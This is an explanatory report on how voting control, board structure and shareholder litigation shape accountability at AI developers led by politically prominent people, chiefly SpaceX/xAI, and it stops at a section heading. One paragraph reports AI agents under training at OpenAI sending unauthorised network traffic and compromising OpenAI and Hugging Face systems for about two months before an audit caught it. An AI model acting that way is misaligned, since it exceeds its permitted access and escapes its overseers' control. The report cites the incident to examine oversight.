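# Corporate governance and accountability of AI developers led by politically prominent people

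## What corporate governance is and who counts as a politically prominent leader

Corporate governance is the set of rules, votes and contracts that determine who runs a company and who can overrule or replace them. It matters mainly to investors at most companies, but it matters to the wider public at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because a few people there make the safety decisions: whether to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, and whether to disclose what they know about its risks.

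A politically prominent leader is a founder, chief executive or chair of an AI developer who also holds public office, pays for election campaigns on a large scale, or leads the public debate on policies that affect their own company. Elon Musk fits this definition most fully. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026 and has since renamed it twice, first as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

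### How a company divides power

Shareholders own the company and vote, mainly to elect the directors who form its board. The board appoints the chief executive, can usually dismiss them, and approves the company's largest commitments. Executives run the business from day to day. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. If they breach these duties, a shareholder can bring a derivative lawsuit, which is a suit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. The charter, a founding document that the company files with a state, fixes how many votes each share carries. In a public benefit corporation, the charter also names a public purpose, which directors must weigh against shareholders' returns.

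A few investment firms are often the most influential shareholders in a young technology company. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual arrangement, in which venture capital firms invest early, receive shares with special privileges, and insist on board seats. Through the board, they influence who joins and leaves senior management, what the budget is, and whether the company is sold.

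Founders who want to keep control while selling shares to the public often use dual-class shares, two kinds of share, one with more votes than the other. Google and Facebook (now Meta) adopted them before going public, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. A founder with enough votes to choose most of the board is a controlling shareholder. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to dual-class shares in a letter to SpaceX, arguing that a single class of voting stock keeps the board accountable to all shareholders.

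When one holder or group has most of the votes in a business, stock exchanges treat it as a controlled company and exempt it from some rules on independent directors. These are board members with no job at the company and no material tie to it or its leader. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would rely on such exemptions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also relies on them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

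### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on a Thursday, and on Monday a tester finds that the model can break into a hospital's computer network with very little human help. She can report the finding and urge a delay, but she can order one only if the company's safety framework gives her that power. The framework is the company's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. If it doesn't give her the power, the finding goes to an executive and then to the chief executive, who can stop the release with one message.

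If the chief executive wants to go ahead, the board can order a delay or appoint a more cautious replacement. But outside directors have other jobs and depend on management for most of what they know, and they may not hear of the finding before Thursday. Shareholders cannot order anyone to hold back a model. They can vote against directors at the next annual meeting, sell their shares or sue, but by then the model has been in use for months. Outside the company, a regulator might have the legal power to block the release, and a large customer could refuse to buy. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the model after Thursday. Any power that takes effect later than that cannot change this decision, though it may affect the next one.

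If the chief executive holds most of the votes, directors who overrule him can lose their seats, and shareholders who object cannot outvote him. Only he and whoever has power over the company from outside can then stop the release. SpaceX comes close to this. Only holders of its ten-vote Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and he controls those shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, called the provision "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, since boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive.

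Formal authority can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. As Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days under a new board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but lacked the support of the staff and investors on whom the company depended.

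### What accountability requires

Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the oversight of AI developers, calls the duty to explain "answerability". It argues that a record with a name on it provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy, a change in the institution or a sanction.

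The hospital example shows how accountability differs from transparency, responsibility and legal liability. Publishing the tester's finding makes the developer transparent, but nobody has to answer readers' questions about it. The executive who approved the release is responsible for it even if nobody ever asks her why. If a hospital sues and wins, the company is legally liable and must pay, perhaps years later, but no named person has to give a reason. The executive is accountable when a board or a regulator can call her in, hear her reasons, and then reverse the decision, cut her pay or dismiss her.

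A company can make a very large payment without doing that last part. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company pays, so the shareholders who objected share the cost with the other shareholders.

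Rosenbacke and colleagues put three questions to any organisation that builds or uses advanced AI:

1. Who inside the organisation has the power to say no, and who must answer for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object to it?
3. Is there still time to check a new system once AI does much of the work of building it?

They require an answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has either used or tested in front of independent observers. They value an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" more than a description of a process. They also warn against scoring companies by the number of stops, because frequent stops may reflect either vigilance or poor earlier work. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

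An incident at OpenAI illustrates the question about time. In May 2026, the company's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that it was training and testing. Although the engineers had full access to the agents, they understood what the traffic meant only after an audit in July, about two months later. In the meantime, the agents had compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

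The three questions are a sensible but untried test. The proposal is conceptual, and it acknowledges that none of the theories it draws on shows that its measures would work. A company could also name someone with the power to stop a release, but that person might never dare to use it. In the proposal's example from banking, the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, yet never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. People with such powers are probably least likely to use them against someone who is politically powerful.

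### Four kinds of political prominence

The clearest kind of political prominence is holding office. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, in the first months of 2025 while he ran his companies. Another kind is funding campaigns. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections.

Public advocacy is the most common kind of political prominence among AI developers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12, 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction but left the details open. Even a sincere advocate may be arguing about rules that will bind his own company and its rivals.

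Companies can also hire former officials. Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's White House, sits on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. When Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, the new board included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Such a hire brings contacts and knowledge of government, but does not by itself make the chief executive politically prominent. It matters most when combined with one of the other kinds.

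A rich founder can pay for better lawyers and a famous one can win over the public, but a politically prominent leader may also be able to influence the officials who regulate the company, buy from it, or decide whether to prosecute it. Often these officials all work for the same government. SpaceX holds major contracts with NASA and the Department of Defense, so the government that oversees it also needs its rockets. At the outset, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether governments can control companies they rely on for their own operations.

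Governments can also influence developers. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over the military use of its models, and a leader who takes public positions may attract retaliation as easily as favours. Access to officials gives a leader an opportunity to influence them, but showing that the leader used it, or that it worked, requires separate evidence.

### Five developers compared

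The table gives the position in early December 2026, with the vote figure for SpaceX dating from just before its listing in June.

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds most votes | Who can dismiss the leader | Leader's political role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Subsidiary of SpaceX, a Texas corporation with shares on Nasdaq | Musk, with roughly 85% before the listing according to Mint | Class B shareholders only, and Musk controls that vote | Musk: former government role, campaign funder, public advocate |
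| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not yet listed | No shareholder has a majority; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The board, whose members the Foundation can remove at any time | Altman: public advocate, and partner in the Stargate data-centre project that Trump announced in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with shares on Nasdaq; a controlled company | The seven co-founders jointly, with 50.1% on general matters | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven members | Dario Amodei: public advocate |
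| Meta | Listed corporation with dual-class shares | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect | Zuckerberg: public advocate, notably of openly released models |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, whose listed parent is Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, jointly | Google's management, and Alphabet's board above it | Hassabis: public advocate |

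A person's share of the votes in a company can differ greatly from their share of its ownership. Webull carried a report in August 2026 that Musk owned 48.4% of SpaceX, but his shares that carry ten votes each give him a large majority in any vote.

Anthropic splits control between its founders and a trust. Public shareholders can outvote neither, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to The Tech Portal's account of the November listing, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' joint 50.1%, so the two Amodeis have two votes of seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, but four of the seven directors could do so if they agreed. This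 arrangement spreads power more widely than SpaceX's does. However, the founders are close colleagues who left OpenAI together, and they are not independent of the decisions they would be judging.

OpenAI has a different weakness. The Foundation supervises the company and can replace its board, but in April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on that board.

A leader whom nobody can remove might hold back a dangerous model when ordinary investors would press for its release, or might release it over everyone's objections. Anthropic, which makes the hopeful version of this argument, has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).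 By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, that promise is still untested. It would also be hard to tell whether a cautious decision at Anthropic came from the trust or from Amodei's own views. Better evidence that governance affects safety decisions would be a case in which someone with the power to overrule a leader used it, or credibly threatened to, and the decision changed.

The other open question is whether a leader's political standing weakens the remaining checks, especially those outside the company. Regulators, courts and government customers may be the only ones able to constrain a leader who controls the shareholder votes. Favorable treatment alone doesn't show political influence, since an agency may drop an inquiry because its case was weak, and a company may win a contract because it made the best offer. Evidence of influence would have to come from cases where officials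 treated similar conduct differently, or from documents and testimony about why they acted as they did.

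## Voting control: leaders whom shareholders cannot remove

Elon Musk owns slightly less than half of SpaceX but casts more than four fifths of the votes. He and a few other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the public buys Class A shares, which carry one. The two classes differ only in voting power and have the same rights to dividends and the company's assets.

### What the Class B shares can do

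SpaceX's amended prospectus of June 2026, *S-1/A#2*, lists the rights Class B holders have beyond their ten votes per share. Voting separately, they elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. They can remove those directors at any time, with or without cause, and fill the vacancies. Certain mergers and any change to Class B rights also require their approval. Only they can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chair.

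Class B holders can do all this by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. Musk held 91.6% of the class at the listing, so in practice he can replace most of the board by signing a written consent himself.

Musk's share of the Class B stock is more likely to rise than to fall. A Class B share turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it, so each sale by another insider increases Musk's percentage of the remaining Class B shares. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities that its charter permits. The charter also authorises 10 billion Class C shares, which carry no votes. SpaceX had issued none by the time it listed, but it could use them to raise money or pay staff without weakening Musk's control.

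As a controlled company, SpaceX may let directors who are not independent choose board candidates and set executives' pay, and it uses this exemption. It may also do without a majority of independent directors, but by its own count five of its eight directors were independent at the listing.

Ordinary shareholders can still propose resolutions, but only if they have held at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting him. SpaceX has also limited shareholders' right to sue. Bruce Herbert, whose investment firm has challenged Musk at Tesla, told Reuters that the combination creates "a total lack of accountability", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

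### The arithmetic of control

At the listing SpaceX had about 7.38 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares. Musk held 0.85 billion of the first and 5.22 billion of the second, which is about 46% of all the shares. His share of the votes follows:

- Musk's votes: 0.85 + (10 × 5.22) = 53.0 billion
- All votes: 7.38 + (10 × 5.70) = 64.3 billion
- Musk's share: 53.0 ÷ 64.3 = 82.4%

Other published figures differ because they include different shares. If the calculation includes 350 million Class B shares that Musk can buy with his options, he has 93.6% of the class and 84.4% of the votes. According to a May 4 filing reported by The Standard, he had 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes. The lower equity figure may leave out shares he has not yet earned, since removing those from the pre-listing totals gives about 42%.

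Musk's 48.4% stake in SpaceX, reported in the latest ownership filing from August 2026, includes both the options and the unearned shares. Its 6.42 billion shares carry more than 82% of the votes, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*. About 1.30 billion of those shares vest (become fully his) only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. Musk wrote on X that many of them depend on "extremely crazy good outcomes", but Webull noted that he can already vote them. Without them, he would still have had about 78% of the votes at the listing.

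A founder can keep control with far less. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company and holds all its ten-vote shares, while everyone else has one vote per share. Then:

founder's share of the votes = 10*x* ÷ (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

The founder has a majority of the votes when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above 1/11 (about 9.1%). A founder with 20% of the shares gets 71% of the votes. Musk gets somewhat less than the formula gives for his stake, because about a seventh of his shares are Class A and other insiders hold some of the Class B.

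Musk can control SpaceX's board with less than one eleventh of the company. Class B holders elect most of the directors for as long as any Class B shares exist, so he needs only a majority of that class. Other insiders held about 477 million Class B shares at the listing. If they kept them, Musk could keep slightly more Class B shares than that, about 3.6% of the company, and sell the rest of his stock. He would then have only about 22% of the total vote, and other shareholders could elect three directors against his wishes, but he would still choose the other five and nobody else could dismiss him.

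### The directors

These eight people formed SpaceX's board at the listing. The last column gives the company's own judgment under the stock exchange's definition.

| Director | Elected by | Ties to Musk and SpaceX | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | Chief executive and chair | No |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | SpaceX's president since 2008 | No |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | Runs Valor, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI; former Tesla director; sits on the boards of two other Musk companies | No |
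| Donald Harrison | Class B | Executive at Google, which is a shareholder and a customer | Yes |
| Luke Nosek | Class B | Co-founder, like Musk, of the payments company PayPal | Yes |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All voting shares | Tesla director | Yes |
| Randy Glein | All voting shares | Co-founder of DFJ Growth, an investor in SpaceX; observed board meetings from 2009 | Yes |
| Steve Jurvetson | All voting shares | SpaceX director since 2009; Tesla director until 2020 | Yes |

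A ninth director, the venture capitalist Roelof Botha, joined within a week of the listing, and SpaceX classed him as independent too. He was PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026).

The exchange defines independence by jobs and money, so a director can qualify as independent after twenty years of working alongside the chief executive. Such directors know the business and may be able to speak frankly to Musk in private. But Musk can remove any of them, because he controls the Class B vote for five seats and decides the others with his 82% of all votes.

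Gracias has the largest financial tie. An xAI subsidiary has agreed to pay Valor about $20.2 billion over the life of three equipment leases, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. He sits on the committee that sets executives' pay and recommends directors.

The board may need to reassess Harrison's independence. It noted that business between SpaceX and his employer, Google, had not exceeded the greater of $200,000 or 5% of either company's revenue in any of the last three financial years. Google has since agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $920 million a month. At full delivery, that is about $11 billion a year, roughly a third of SpaceX's annualized second-quarter revenue.

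SpaceX planned only two board committees at its listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Neither committee's stated duties included AI safety.

### Why the removal clause is uncommon

SpaceX's removal clause is uncommon because boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive. At other companies, "controllers rely on their power to replace the board," Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie of Reuters. A founder at such companies who loses a board vote can therefore prevail only by dismissing the directors who voted against him.

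The extra step matters in an emergency. Suppose the directors in the hospital example hear of the tester's finding on Wednesday, a day before the release. At an ordinary controlled company, they can dismiss the chief executive that evening and appoint someone who will delay the release. The founder can then replace them and return to his post, but he has to do so openly, and staff, investors and regulators will want to know what the directors had found. Even if the directors are replaced, they may still delay the model or at least make its danger public.

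SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive. They could leave him in office and vote to delay a release, but he could remove the five Class B directors before anyone carried out the decision. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, although they could not make the dismissal last.

### Meta, Alphabet and Tesla

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same ten-to-one voting ratio. Wang and Binnie recount that many early investors also held ten-vote shares when the company listed in 2012, and that his share of the votes grew as they sold. He has owned roughly 13.5% of Meta in recent years, almost all of it in ten-vote shares, which gives him about 61% of the votes by the formula above. Meta's board, unlike SpaceX's, can formally dismiss him, but he can then replace the board.

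Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes, but neither has a majority alone, and both gave up their executive posts in 2019. The board can therefore dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without dismissing a controlling shareholder. A founder who wanted to overrule the board would need the other's support, though the two are old friends and may not often disagree. This makes Alphabet less dependent on one person's judgment than Meta or SpaceX.

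Tesla has a single class of share, and Musk owned about 20% in November 2025. Its investors have challenged him over his pay and over Tesla's purchase of his solar company, SolarCity. That November, one of their proposals won 49% of the vote, according to The Standard. At SpaceX, a proposal that Musk opposed would get less than 18% even if every other shareholder supported it. But Tesla's shareholders have also backed very large pay awards for him. A leader with a minority of the votes can stay in charge for a long time if investors believe the company's value depends on him.

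### The case for founder control

Musk has argued that he should have more control over Tesla because it is building AI and robots. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in those fields without about 25% of the votes. On an earnings call in July 2025 he said he wanted enough control to keep the company going in a good direction, but not so much that shareholders couldn't throw him out if he went "crazy". By that test he has too much control of SpaceX, where he has more than three times the share of votes he asked for at Tesla and other shareholders cannot remove him without his consent.

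Some investors are content with that. Joel Shulman, whose fund holds SpaceX shares, told Reuters that he would rather have Musk "making these decisions". His reason is financial: he thinks Musk is brilliant at building new things and creating wealth. The argument that founder control makes AI safer is a different one, and it needs three premises:

1. Outside investors press a developer to release models quickly.
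2. A founder with enough votes can refuse them.
3. The founder cares about safety and will use that power for it.

The first premise has some merit. SpaceX's shares fell by 11% after its first quarterly results as a listed company, although revenue had nearly doubled, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. A chief executive who could lose his job over such a fall might well hurry the next product. But investors also press for caution, as Meta's shareholders did over children's safety. A founder may also have his own reasons to hurry. Much of Musk's pay at SpaceX depends on launching huge data centres into space and colonising Mars, so he would gain from moving fast even if no other investor asked him to.

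The second premise is true of shareholders' votes at SpaceX and Meta, but voting control does not give a founder power over customers, lenders or staff. An AI developer needs billions of dollars for computers, and its funders can refuse to provide more. Even if shareholders cannot dismiss the founder, the company can run out of cash, so a founder who delays a profitable model for too long may have to release it to pay the bills.

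The third premise is the hardest to check from outside, as Musk's record shows. In March 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to SpaceX's prospectus, he became chief executive of xAI that same month. He may have been sincere both times, since someone who expects others to press ahead might prefer to compete with them. But an investor who used the letter to predict how he would run an AI company would have been badly wrong.

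In a hypothetical case, a founder meets all three premises at first. She holds most of the votes, and in her company's first year she delays a model for four months despite complaints from investors. Two years later a rival has overtaken the company, and she concludes that the delay was a mistake. Investors who now want caution cannot outvote her, and she can replace any director who argues for it. Her voting control, which used to protect the careful policy, now protects the opposite one without any amendment to the charter.

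A founder can also change her mind in the other direction, and a board answerable to thousands of shareholders may be no more consistent. But changing the policy of a widely held company usually takes the agreement of many people, which gives opponents time to object, while a controlling founder can change it alone. The safety argument for founder control therefore holds only if the founder stays careful for as long as the control lasts, which may be longer than her career. SpaceX has set no date on which its Class B shares lose their extra votes, and Musk can transfer his to family members and certain trusts without converting them, so control could pass to someone whose views on AI are unknown.

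A narrower form of protection would answer some of these objections. A charter could bar the board from dismissing a chief executive for delaying a model, but let it dismiss one for releasing a model against the advice of the company's own testers. The founder could then still refuse investors who wanted a faster release, but could not use the same votes to overrule everyone who wanted to wait. However, boards would have to agree on what counts as a safety delay, and a failing chief executive might claim one to keep the job. SpaceX's clause protects Musk whatever the reason for removing him.

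### What research on dual-class companies has found

Economists have mostly asked whether these structures are good for investors. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied US dual-class companies and separated insiders' share of the profits from their share of the votes. Companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger share of the profits, and less when they had a larger share of the votes. The pattern was statistically weaker in tests meant to rule out the possibility that a company's value had affected its share structure.

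*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies started out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that the advantage faded in the years after listing. A founder's vision may be most valuable when a company is young, while the voting structure stays in place long afterwards. This is the main argument for a "sunset", a clause that turns all shares into one-vote shares after a fixed number of years.

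Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that controllers have less financial reason to make good decisions as their stake in the company shrinks. A founder with 5% of the shares bears only five cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs the company, but may enjoy all the private benefits, such as prestige or a favourable deal with another of his businesses.

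That objection has little force against Musk today, because he would bear nearly half of any loss in SpaceX's value. It would have much more force if he sold shares until his stake was close to 3.6%, which would still let him choose most of the board. Shareholder discipline may also be weaker at SpaceX than at the companies in these studies. Investors normally pay less for shares with poor voting rights, which gives a founder a reason to offer better rights. But Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Reuters that SpaceX is so large that many fund managers feel they have to buy it.

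None of this research measured safety. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients bear most of the harm, and even a founder who owns the whole company may pay for very little of it. A large stake gives Musk a strong reason to protect SpaceX's value, but that will only sometimes lead him to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Renting computing power to rivals

Musk's control of SpaceX also gives him power over computers that two of xAI's competitors use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at SpaceX's AI data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. It would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

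Google's lease costs $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, subject to conditions on delivery, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* explains that the contract allows termination on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026.

Anthropic has since expanded its arrangement with SpaceX. Its amended prospectus of November 2026 covers two agreements, which together will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that termination notice is possible from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other, so the capacity could be gone by early April and the end of May respectively. Other suppliers may not have replacement capacity ready by then.

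SpaceX depends heavily on these two tenants and would also lose a great deal if it ended their leases. The Next Web reported that SpaceX's AI division took in $2.6 billion in the second quarter, almost all of it from renting out processors. In August, Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he reportedly told them that revenue per processor mattered more than scores on performance tests. SpaceX had already told investors in its first amended prospectus that it expected physical infrastructure, more than models, to set AI companies apart. There is no public evidence that Musk has used the leases to influence what either tenant builds.

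The leases complicate both companies' public positions on the pace of AI. In September 2026, Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow the industry down. On November 18, he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic wanted significantly more of SpaceX's computing power, and he mentioned a possible 10 gigawatts. The companies had announced no such contract. Anthropic could use the extra capacity to serve existing customers or test models more thoroughly, but it could also use it to train larger models sooner.

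Musk can decide how much of that capacity Anthropic keeps. If he gave notice on the first agreement in January, Anthropic would have about three months to find a replacement. He could remove any SpaceX director who tried to stop him.

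## Shareholder lawsuits and deals between companies under one leader

Shareholders who cannot outvote Elon Musk can still sue him. A Tesla shareholder with nine shares persuaded a judge to cancel Musk's pay award, worth up to $55.8 billion, though a higher court later restored it. SpaceX has adopted bylaws that prevent anyone with so few shares from bringing a similar case.

### What directors owe the company

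The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and give the decision reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Most Delaware companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware law does not let companies excuse them from paying damages for disloyalty.

The duty of oversight is part of directors' duty of loyalty. Delaware's Court of Chancery set it out in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. They are liable if they made no such effort or consciously ignored the system's warnings, but not if they tried in good faith and did it badly.

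For two decades, almost every claim of this kind failed before trial. In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Food safety was central to a company that sold only ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it and did not require managers to report on it. Blue Bell pointed to inspections by food regulators, but the court said these did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

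Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery let it proceed in 2021 because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

The same reasoning could cover AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and a dangerous model threatens an AI developer about as directly as contaminated food threatens an ice cream maker. A board that never asked for safety test results would look much like Blue Bell's. But if the board has a safety committee, a shareholder can't simply claim that it failed to set up oversight, and would have to show that the committee received a warning and consciously did nothing.

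A lawsuit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds suggests how hard that is. Shareholders sued after hackers used the company's products to break into government agencies and businesses in 2020. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the suit in 2022. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, and the complaint did not show that the directors had let the company break the law. Judges find bad faith more readily when directors tolerate lawbreaking than when they accept a business risk, so laws that require safety testing would make these suits stronger.

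Even then, a board that heard a tester's warning, discussed it for an hour and voted to release the model would probably escape liability, however much harm followed. Under oversight law, directors can be liable for failing to pay attention, but rarely for a bad decision made after considering the risk.

### A shareholder with $10,000

A hypothetical investor buys 74 shares of SpaceX at the listing price of $135, for about $10,000. Some months later, xAI releases a model even though its testers have warned the board in writing. Criminals use the model to attack hospitals, and SpaceX's shares fall by 30%. She loses about $3,000 and says the board ignored the warnings.

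She could bring a derivative lawsuit against the directors, but any money recovered would go to SpaceX. If the suit recovered $1 billion, her part of the gain would be about $5.65 at the listing valuation of $1.77 trillion. That is too little to justify paying a lawyer, so law firms usually take such cases for a share of what they recover.

She could instead claim that SpaceX misled investors about the model. The loss would then be her own, and in most companies she could join a class action, in which thousands of investors with the same complaint share one case. Her chances depend heavily on where the company has its legal home:

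| | Delaware | Nevada | SpaceX, in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares she needs for a derivative suit | Any number | Any number | 3% of the company |
| What she must prove | Directors consciously disregarded the warning | Fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of law | Fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing breach of law |
| Records she can ask for before suing | Board minutes and other formal papers | Very few at a listed company | Formal records, but few emails or texts |
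| Class action for misled investors | Usually available | Usually available | Banned |

In Delaware, a shareholder who wants to sue directors for failing to oversee the company would begin by asking for the board's papers, which requires some evidence of wrongdoing. She would then have to persuade a judge that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue them. Most oversight suits fail at this stage. If hers survived, the directors would probably settle, because a trial would expose what they had known.

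Nevada, where Musk first set up xAI, would also let her sue with 74 shares. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that directors are liable only if they knew their conduct was wrongful, so even gross negligence is not enough. A director who had read the testers' warning and sincerely thought it exaggerated would not be liable.

A shareholder with $10,000 of SpaceX stock could not start a derivative suit alone, because doing so requires holding 3% of the company's shares. That stake was worth roughly $53 billion at the listing, according to Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes*. Shareholders may pool their holdings, but it would take about 5.3 million people with $10,000 each to reach the threshold. Together they would need some 392 million shares, about 70% of the shares SpaceX sold to the public in June. Even if they reached it, the court would presume that the directors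 had acted in good faith and on an informed basis.

In 2025, Texas passed the law that permits this threshold. SpaceX told investors that a federal court had upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, but warned that others might challenge its own rule.

There is a reasonable case for requiring shareholders to own a minimum stake before they can sue, because defending a weak lawsuit costs a company money and most of its shareholders may not want the suit. At a company worth $2 billion, a 3% rule would require $60 million of stock, which a large pension fund might well own. At SpaceX, the same rule excludes almost everyone except Musk, a few early investors and the largest fund managers. A fixed dollar threshold would filter out trivial suits without making directors harder to sue as the company grew.

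### SpaceX's ban on class actions

The woman would have to bring her other claim, that SpaceX misled her, in the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. If a court made a final ruling that the claim could not be heard there, it would go to arbitration, where private arbitrators decide instead of a judge. National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that some federal fraud claims would go to arbitration because only federal courts can hear them. She would have no jury and would have to bring her case alone, although SpaceX may combine similar claims.

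Few people would spend tens of thousands of dollars to recover $3,000. But under SpaceX's bylaws, when investors file more than three similar claims within three years, the first goes ahead as a test case while the others wait, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The first claim's result sets a benchmark for the others but does not bind them, so each investor must still press a separate claim.

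Class actions recover far more for investors than regulators do. Labaton, a law firm with an interest in the subject because it represents shareholders, cites $3.7 billion in settlements in 2024, against $345 million recovered by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Until September 2025, the SEC's policy in effect prevented companies from listing if they required shareholders to arbitrate disputes. The SEC then changed its position, and SpaceX became the first major company to list with such a requirement, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*.

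The ban may be weakest for claims heard in court. Federal law strongly supports agreements to arbitrate claims individually, but according to the National Law Review, SpaceX cannot rely on that law for claims that stay in the Texas Business Court. Lawyers interviewed in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) expected a challenge to the clauses and thought that SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. No such challenge appears to have reached a court by early December 2026.

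Delaware might allow similar mandatory arbitration clauses. Its legislature restricted them in 2025, but *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the restriction does not cover an investor's own claims under federal securities law. Other lawyers dispute that reading.

### The Tesla pay case

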